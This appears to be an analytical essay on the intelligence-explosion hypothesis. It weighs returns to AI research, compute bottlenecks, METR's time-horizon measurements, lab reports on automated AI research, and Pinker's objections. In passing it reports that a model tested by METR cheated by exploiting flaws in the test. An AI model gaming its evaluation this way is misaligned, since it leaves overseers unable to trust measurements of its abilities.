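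Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies wholly above it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, 2026) works out what Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would mean. If AI systems took over all the research, r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. With an r of 0.83, progress would slow after the initial jump from automation.

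Ho and Whitfill warn that these estimates rest on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and they call for experiments. The biggest problem is the rate of efficiency progress, which Tadepalli puts at anywhere from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. That range alone is enough to move r from 0.5 to 2.3. The historical figures may also be too high to apply to an explosion on fixed hardware. Davidson points out that researchers in recent years have had ever more computing power, and may have made the easy discoveries that became available at each new scale. With a fixed supply of chips, those discoveries would run out.

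Tadepalli argues that even an r above 1 would not be enough. Simple growth models assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI systems do per unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks they can do. If only efficiency improves, people remain the bottleneck on the tasks AI cannot do, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed amount of computing power over more tasks. Efficiency and capability each have their own returns to research effort, and both returns must be above 1.

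Tadepalli's central estimate for capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, so efficiency looks like the tighter constraint. When he drew values at random from the plausible range of every input, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. We would therefore learn more from better measurements of that rate than from any further refinement of the model. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which is the subject of a separate dispute.

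### Could researchers do without more computing power?

Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and enough chips for ten large experiments a month. It then gets 1,000 AI researchers but no more chips. If every improvement needs a large experiment, the extra researchers achieve nothing. If they can design better experiments, or learn the same things from smaller ones, progress speeds up. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is zero, the laboratory needs researchers and chips in fixed proportions. If it is between zero and one, adding researchers helps, but only up to a limit. If it is one or more, there is no such limit.

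The table uses the standard economic formula with equal weight on labour and computing power. It shows how much faster research becomes when only labour increases.

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No faster | No faster | No faster |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 15 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | No ceiling |
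| 2.58 | 35 times | 3,200 times | No ceiling |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson puts the ceiling at about 30 for the case of 0.83. Epoch AI had argued that, if labour and computing power are complements in this way, a software-driven acceleration can last only until computing power becomes the bottleneck. Epoch also admitted that it knew of no good estimate of how strong the effect is. Even under this formula, unlimited AI labour would compress a year of software progress into about 12 days. The ceiling would stop progress from accelerating further, and rising difficulty would then slow it down, but a great deal could happen first.

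Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by buying far more computing power per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an explosion if r were also high enough.

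Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest current models, which would make each experiment more expensive as models grow. Research would then depend on how many of these experiments a company can afford, and the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow an elasticity below zero, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms would not help either, because they would make the experiments and the largest models cheaper to train by the same proportion. An explosion with a fixed supply of chips would then require each discovery to make the next one so much easier that human researchers could have set it off without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

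Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both come from the same 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, a ratio from a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because the assumption effectively holds the number of large experiments constant.

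The dispute is therefore about whether small experiments can replace large ones. In a Forethought report, Eth and Davidson note that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, and suggest that they could continue to do so. Chan and colleagues add that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that further research might improve these methods. But a small experiment may reveal little about what works at the largest scale. Chan and colleagues judge the evidence mixed and want AI companies to report how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

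### Tasks that resist speeding up

Thorstad argues that a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If engineers eliminate nine-tenths of a program's running time but cannot reduce the rest, the program runs only ten times faster. AI research likewise includes tasks that people still have to do, and a few of them could be bottlenecks for everything else.

The share of research that still needs people could also shrink. Tadepalli estimates that each time AI systems become able to handle tasks twice as long, they can take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. Three such doublings would leave less than 7% of it. This assumes that tasks are hard to automate because they are long, but some short tasks may be hard for other reasons. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the bottleneck,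 but they know of no data showing which tasks will remain.

Some steps take time however clever the researchers are. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most important of these, since they can last three months or more. Developers could avoid some of this wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how far this can go. Even if every round of improvement took the same amount of time, as in Ord's example, a system could gain a great deal in a few rounds if each gain were larger than the last.

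Hardware takes longer still. In an argument that Steven Pinker later used, Naam imagined a superintelligent machine that instantly designs a better microprocessor for itself. Someone would still have to manufacture the chip, which takes a factory with filtered air and specialized equipment, materials from around the world, and a lot of energy. Each of these takes time to obtain. Naam is right that this would slow any explosion that depended on new chips, but his argument doesn't apply to a software explosion.

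### Physical limits

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later studied the brain, accepted in 2008 that a computer able to design faster computers might speed up progress for a while. But he argued that there would still be limits to how big and fast computers could become, and that people would have reached the same limits a little later without such a machine, so there would be no singularity.

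According to Thorstad, many experts expect the regular doubling of transistor numbers to end soon, or believe it already has, for three reasons. Packing more transistors into the same area has greatly increased the energy flowing through a circuit, and too much energy overheats it. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and quantum effects make smaller ones unreliable. New chip factories also cost billions.

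These are limits on one way of building computers, and Hutter thinks present machines are still very far from the limits set by physics. Physical limits would eventually stop an intelligence explosion, but Hawkins's conclusion also depends on how far above human intelligence those limits are. If they are close to it, he is right that nothing like a singularity would happen. If they are far above it, a machine could reach them sooner than people could, as the hypothesis predicts.

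### S-curves and Kurzweil's milestones

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, accused Kurzweil of mistaking the beginning of an S-curve for an exponential. An S-curve rises quickly, then levels off as it approaches a ceiling, as a population does when it fills its habitat. In the simplest version, the proportional growth rate is k(1 − A/K), where A is the current level, K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate far below the ceiling. This rate is 1% lower than in a true exponential when the level is at 1% of the ceiling, 10% lower at 10%, and 50% lower at 50%. Someone with data from only the early part of the curve could easily miss the difference.

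Kurzweil answered that each technology follows its own S-curve, and a new technology takes over when the old one slows down. Computing had moved from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits, while its overall growth continued. Modis thought the whole series must level off too, and he is surely right in the long run, since nothing physical grows forever. But if early data cannot reveal a ceiling, they also cannot show that it is near. Ord similarly points out that a hyperbolic curve might fit for only a short time and still cover a very large range of capabilities before it breaks down. The S-curve argument therefore undermines Kurzweil's dates and shows that growth must end, but not that it would end before superintelligence.

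Kurzweil also supported his forecast with a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. On logarithmic scales the points lie close to a straight line, which seems to show that important changes have been coming faster and faster for billions of years. Critics, including the biologist PZ Myers, objected that Kurzweil had chosen events that fitted the line. He responded with a chart based on 15 lists from other sources, and the pattern remained.

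Using other people's lists does not remove the problem, because the lists may share a bias. People know the recent past better and divide it more finely. A list might count the telephone, radio and television as three events but the whole development of stone tools as one. If the gap between listed events is roughly proportional to how long ago they happened, the points will form a straight line whenever the list is made. An author in 1900 could have drawn a similar chart, with the changes crowding together towards 1900. This criticism removes a piece of evidence for accelerating change in general, but it does not affect Good's argument, which never relied on the history of life.

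### Does intelligence grow with computing power, or with the world around it?

Thorstad's last reason is that large increases in computing power have produced much smaller increases in performance. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues' survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If intelligence behaves the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow much faster than exponentially.

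How serious this is depends on the units. A chess player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, so a rating that rises in a straight line means exponentially better odds against a fixed opponent. Thorstad asks defenders of the hypothesis for a plausible measure that does grow exponentially. One candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. But Tadepalli attributes only 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power, which an explosion on fixed chips would lack.

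In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that an intelligence explosion is implausible. He held that intelligence depends not only on a brain but also on a body, an environment, other people and a civilization's accumulated tools and knowledge. In his view, a gifted child who grew up alone in the wilderness would not become a scientist, and people with exceptionally high IQs rarely make exceptional discoveries. A machine with a better "brain" would face the same limits, because its surroundings would determine which problems it met and what it could learn. Chollet also argued that science already improves itself, since discoveries produce better tools for making discoveries. Yet he saw only roughly linear progress, even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially.

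Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees share the world with humans and have not built a civilization, so differences between brains must matter a great deal. AI systems also learn from the written record of human civilization, and many copies can work together, so they start with much of what Chollet thought an isolated mind would lack. Chollet's argument is stronger where knowledge has to come from new observations. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can quickly test a change to an AI program, whereas progress in biology may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. An explosion could therefore go much further in programming and mathematics than in medicine. Chollet's argument makes it unlikely that a single isolated machine would rapidly become superior at everything, but it doesn't rule out a slower rise in which many machines learn from the world as they change it.

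## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is already speeding up parts of its own development, but nobody has shown that the effect is strong enough to sustain itself. In November 2026 METR reported that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because its researchers were using AI. One doubling is not an intelligence explosion, because the next improvement may not increase the pace again.

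### How METR computes a time horizon

METR usually reports the time horizon at a 50% success rate, but it also calculates one at 80%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first hires professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the length of the task. The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and one way to write it is:

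chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is one half), and β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would be faster. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check. In other studies, METR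 found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the quality of the whole result.

### The readings and the doubling times

The first four rows below are measurements that METR recalculated in January 2026 using a larger set of 228 tasks. The last two rows come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
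| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised its estimates for recent models by up to about a quarter, so the January figures for the later models are somewhat high.

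The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. METR's January estimates are 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A five-hour horizon would grow to about 18 hours in a year at the first rate, 34 hours at the second and 86 hours at the third. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

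None of these rates is by itself evidence of an explosion, because companies could keep the doubling time constant by spending more on researchers and chips every year. The shorter doubling times since 2023 and 2024 are consistent with accelerating growth, but METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one.

METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. If an agent completes nearly all the tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond most of the data, so a few results can change the estimate greatly. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 was already 2.8 to 12.2 hours. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the reading also depended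 heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated by exploiting flaws in the test.

METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks, which it described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

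### What the laboratories report

Companies can observe AI research much more directly than outsiders can, but they choose what to measure and publish. Anthropic's best-known figure is that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025. The 80% figure measures only who wrote the code, not who decided what to build or whether the code improved a model.

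In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which makes the figure hard for anyone else to check.

The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the company defines such an intern as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would be a few days' work for an experienced person. OpenAI itself judged that the system met this definition. It hopes to have a more capable "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

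OpenAI released more detailed figures in November, reported in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models. OpenAI cautioned that the increases might partly reflect changes in which tasks its staff gave the agents.

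These success rates are far below what METR's readings would suggest. An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of roughly that length, whereas METR's reading for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that real research is much messier. He also found that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The comparison is rough, because the companies' models and tasks differ, and OpenAI's researchers may give agents tasks they expect to be difficult. But real work is a better guide than benchmarks to whether AI can take over research, and on that evidence agents still fail at most tasks longer than a few hours.

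The amount of work that OpenAI gives to agents has grown faster than their success rate. By October, agents did 5.7 "workdays" of eight continuous hours per researcher each day, up from 0.5. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that an earlier figure, 3.1, measured how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power. Yet the staff attributed most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to humans, which suggests they value the agents mainly for carrying out people's ideas.

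### Has progress become faster?

If AI were greatly accelerating research, models should be improving faster than before. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, which said the company had seen no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. METR reached a higher estimate two months later, after examining the company's internal data from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Its estimate was higher partly because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

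METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI. If we divide the extra speed in that proportion, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is just below the twofold effect that Anthropic had said it did not find, so the difference between the two conclusions is small compared with the uncertainty in either. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

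The estimate warrants caution because it relies on benchmarks that computers can easily score, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgment about data they cannot see.

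OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller change. iXBT reports that OpenAI's models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That is about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for leading models since late 2024, although the two figures cover different models and overlapping periods. Anthropic might be getting more out of AI than OpenAI is, or Anthropic's estimate might be too high.

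Outside researchers have limited means of measuring whether AI is speeding up its own development. In *When AI Builds AI*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that the evidence was insufficient to measure or forecast automated AI research and depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track other measures, such as the share of their research budget spent on computing rather than people. Even METR's evaluations depend on the companies' cooperation. OpenAI had to approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could edit METR's September summary on Claude Opus 5.5.

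### Why far more code can mean little more progress

Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code as before, but METR estimates that Anthropic's models improve only about twice as fast. Part of the explanation is Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, which engineers know as Amdahl's law. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project. If AI makes coding eight times faster, coding shrinks to 5% of the original project time, but the other 60% remains. The project is then about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

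Some of the work left to people may also grow. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, because people have to check much more code.

AI can also improve some parts of a system but not others, which limits the overall gain. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each accounts for half of the computation, improving the first can never cut the total by more than half unless someone also improves the second. Progress accelerates for a while and then slows, a pattern they call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results take little computation to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with new designs that need large training runs.

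### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the feedback was still too weak, by multiplying three quantities. The first is the return to research effort, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. The second is x, the proportional increase in research effort from a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is the effect of better algorithms on capability, which they estimated at 6.5 from the relationship between computing power and index scores. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

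1 × x × 6.5 > 1

so x must exceed about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual value by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed AI had given researchers little help at the start of that period. Anthropic's engineers later said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers overestimated their productivity, which would make the true figure lower still.

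The calculation cannot rule out an explosion, because it averages over a period in which AI became much more useful. The gain from the latest few points may be well above 9%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger. Their threshold is also uncertain. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than the model assumes while algorithms improve at the same rate, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold should be higher.

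METR's November estimate doesn't settle the question either, because the doubling could be a one-time jump. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident of this.

### Could AI agents do the research themselves?

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. But choosing between options is only one part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could carry out entire projects. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not find the answers online. The researchers who wrote the papers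 could judge the agents' work in detail.

One project was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional credits for running experiments. They did all the engineering without human help, including hundreds of experiments, and solved nearly every technical problem. But the authors scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

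The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the authors later identified, but the agents mostly added caveats when they should have changed direction. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

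Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew they were grading an AI's work on questions they had answered themselves. The agents also had only six days for problems that had taken the authors months, and newer models might do better. The most important uncertainty is how much AI progress depends on this kind of research, and how much comes from steadily improving a measurable score, which agents already do well. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they do not know. If most progress comes from improving scores, AI could speed up its own development considerably before it could write a good research paper.

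### Has the singularity begun?

Several leaders of AI companies have said the singularity has begun, but they do not mean that machines are already designing ever more intelligent machines. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". He called AI's help with research a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code without people. As in his July 2026 remark, he was describing accelerating change, which could continue with people directing the research.

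Elon Musk, who controls the company that makes the Grok models, wrote "We have entered the Singularity" on X in January 2026. He was replying to a software founder amazed by how much he could program with AI over the holidays. Musk did not define the term. A large increase in one programmer's output fits the idea of accelerating change but is not evidence of an intelligence explosion.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that AI systems could soon design, build and train more capable successors on their own, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). This is Good's mechanism, but Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote in their post that "We are not there yet". In May 2026, Clark estimated a 60% chance that a system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

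All three men have money at stake. Their companies need a lot of it for chips, and investors are more likely to fund an AI company if they think its products are about to transform the world. Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public when Clark and Favaro published their post. In the same post, they called for a way to slow or pause AI development across the industry. That is harder to explain as salesmanship, though a pause could also protect the companies already in the lead. These interests are a good reason to rely on evidence that others can check, though they don't make the claims false.

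### What researchers expect

AI researchers were about evenly divided on the intelligence-explosion argument before the recent figures appeared. In a survey published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers with papers at two major machine-learning conferences about a version of the argument in which technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years once AI systems do nearly all research and development. Of those who answered, 12% thought the argument quite likely to be broadly correct, 17% thought it likely, 21% gave it about an even chance, 24% thought it unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. When Grace and colleagues repeated the question in 2022 and 2023, slightly more than half gave the argument at least an even chance. All these surveys came before companies used coding agents widely, and respondents were judging what would happen after AI had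 taken over research, not whether it would do so.

More recent forecasts concern a smaller, earlier change. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) whether the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute combines the computing power used for training with the efficiency of the algorithms. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. METR's estimate of a doubling of the pace at Anthropic within about a year makes those probabilities look low, although it covers only one company and uses a different measure.

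Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. His extrapolation assumes that AI will take over the remaining parts of research as quickly as it took over coding. The best reason to doubt that assumption is that the agents were weak at judgment in both METR's new tasks and Kirgis and colleagues' experiment.

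## Why does Pinker reject the idea of superintelligence?

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, thinks intelligence is a collection of mechanisms for solving particular problems, so there is no single quantity that a machine could have far more of than people do. AI agents have so far improved much faster at coding than at judgment, which is roughly what one would expect if he is right. He also thinks knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, and that faster thinking can do little to speed up that testing.

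Pinker's 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* defends the computational theory of mind, which explains knowledge, reasoning and purpose as kinds of information processing. He therefore accepts that machines can be intelligent, which Lucas, Dreyfus and Penrose denied. He also argues that an intelligent machine need not want power, but this concerns how dangerous such machines would be, not whether they will exist.

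### Imagining a future is not evidence for it

In 2008, Pinker wrote in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He argued that imagining a future does not show that it is likely, or even possible. He cited the domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars that futurists imagined when he was a child. In *If You Insist* (2009), he added meat grown in dishes to the list. He also pointed out that the film *2001* had missions to Jupiter and humanlike computers, but its characters still used typewriters.

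He later made the same complaint about arguments. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as objecting that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious assumption after another. Simple arithmetic supports him. If an argument has five independent steps, each 80% likely, its conclusion is only 33% likely, and with ten steps this falls to 11%. Chalmers's argument has three premises and the condition that no defeater occurs, so at 80% each its conclusion would be 41% likely. That is much lower than someone who finds every step convincing would expect, but still far too high to ignore. The calculation also assumes that each step can succeed in only one way, but there may be several routes to human-level AI.

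Pinker's list of failed predictions is less persuasive, because he chose the failures. One of the predictions has since come true on a small scale, when a restaurant in Singapore began selling chicken grown from cells in 2020. People can also predict too little change, as with the typewriters in *2001*. His argument still works well against Good, who was certain of an intelligence explosion but offered no measurements. It is weaker against people who try to measure the returns to research effort, even though their estimates are rough.

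### Intelligence as a collection of devices

Pinker set out his theory of intelligence for a general audience in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In an extract published in Popular Science, *We're told to fear robots*, he describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", meaning software modules that each have knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. He criticizes people who imagine it as "an all-powerful, wish-granting potion" that animals have a little of, humans have more of, and future machines will have most of. People have modules for finding food, winning friends and bringing up children. Computers can do some things people can, such as recognizing faces, and some they can't, such as simulating the climate. Because these problems require different knowledge, Pinker thinks it makes no sense to ask when a machine will "exceed human-level intelligence".

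Pinker gave a more careful version of his argument in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published in Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). He defines intelligence there as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". The same basketball strategy can be smart or stupid depending on whether the team is trying to win or lose, and on whether it is playing under professional or college rules. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that we should expect no singularity, "just better and better gadgets".

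Hutter's formal definition is almost the same, but it averages each agent's success over many environments into a single score. Anyone can calculate such an average, so the dispute is about whether it is useful. If success at one task did not help predict success at others, the average would predict very little. We need evidence, not just a definition, to find out whether it does help.

Pinker's theory also allows for superintelligence, because a large enough collection of gadgets would be superintelligent. But if engineers had to design each gadget separately, the collection would take a long time to build, and improving one gadget would not speed up work on the rest. His theory is therefore a better argument against a sudden rise in machine intelligence than against superintelligence itself.

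Pinker doubts that anyone would want one machine with so many different abilities. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he asks why people would want a single device that could both fly them across the Atlantic and do brain surgery, when specialized devices are so much more efficient. The physicist David Deutsch replied that his washing machine's chip is a general-purpose computer, because programming one became cheaper than designing special electronics. He also argued that nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will require. In 1900, nobody looking for new ways to generate electricity would have thought to study uranium, so a machine that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. This is a strong reason to want a general system for research, even if specialized machines are better for tasks like washing clothes.

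### Human general intelligence

Pinker has long defended IQ testing, which seems to conflict with his view that there is no single quantity of intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical factor these scores share g, for general intelligence. The writer Sarah Constantin asked why g, if it measures something real in humans, would stop making sense well beyond the human maximum.

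Pinker answered in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (July 2022) by comparing g to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with more powerful engines often have better suspension and sound systems, so an overall rating helps buyers. But the rating does not explain how an engine works, and nobody could design a "supervehicle" by extrapolating it. He added that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ score, machines achieved it in the 1970s. A few lines of code could then recall strings of digits far better than any person, but they were no help in curing cancer.

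The digits example shows that a test designed for humans may not measure the same thing in a machine, since a good memory for digits is a sign of other abilities in people but was not in those programs. Machines could still have a general factor of their own, as the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander pointed out in a 2026 reply to Pinker, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He cites studies that found general factors in rats, primates and birds, and suggests that the differences between species may depend largely on how many neurons they have. Such studies make g look less peculiar to humans. But all these animals have brains of related design, so the best evidence about machines has to come from comparing machines.

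### Superintelligence and superpowers

Pinker's best-known analogy, also from the July exchange, compares superintelligence to superpowers. He thinks both words describe what people can imagine instead of how anything works. Anyone can define "superpower" as flight, superhuman strength, X-ray vision and so on, and would recognize a person who had all of them. But no advanced physiology produces the whole set, and athletes couldn't get it from larger doses of steroids. People have built machines that fly and machines that see with X-rays, but each used its own technology, and the concept of a superpower didn't help anyone design either.

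Pinker called the idea incoherent and compared it to a miracle, a perpetual motion machine and a square circle. Aaronson objected that these examples are impossible in different ways. We could recognize a perpetual motion machine if we saw one, but the laws of physics rule it out. A square circle contradicts itself, so there is nothing to recognize. If superintelligence is recognizable but impossible to build, Pinker needs an argument about what is physically possible, and Aaronson saw no such argument.

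Aaronson countered that it would be surprising if the human brain were close to the best that physics allows. The width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a limited supply of energy all restricted its size. Evolution also had no reason to make it good at advanced mathematics, which did not help anyone survive. A computer in a data centre can be much larger and use far more power.

He also imagined a 19th-century sceptic hearing about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic could reasonably have asked why anyone would expect one invention to do such different things. The general-purpose computer does them all by processing symbols. The example shows that one mechanism can produce very different abilities, though it doesn't prove that intelligence works this way.

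Pinker replied that a thing can be physically possible and still never happen. People in the 1960s predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which would break no law of physics but would be very hard to build and hardly worth having. He argued that matching people at "everything" would mean solving thousands of hard problems, and he saw no economic reason to copy a whole human. Aaronson thought they mostly disagreed about timing. In his view, the 19th-century sceptic would have been right to warn engineers that the work might take a century, but wrong to conclude that the device made no sense. Pinker's economic doubt has become much harder to defend now that investors value companies such as Anthropic so highly for selling general-purpose models.

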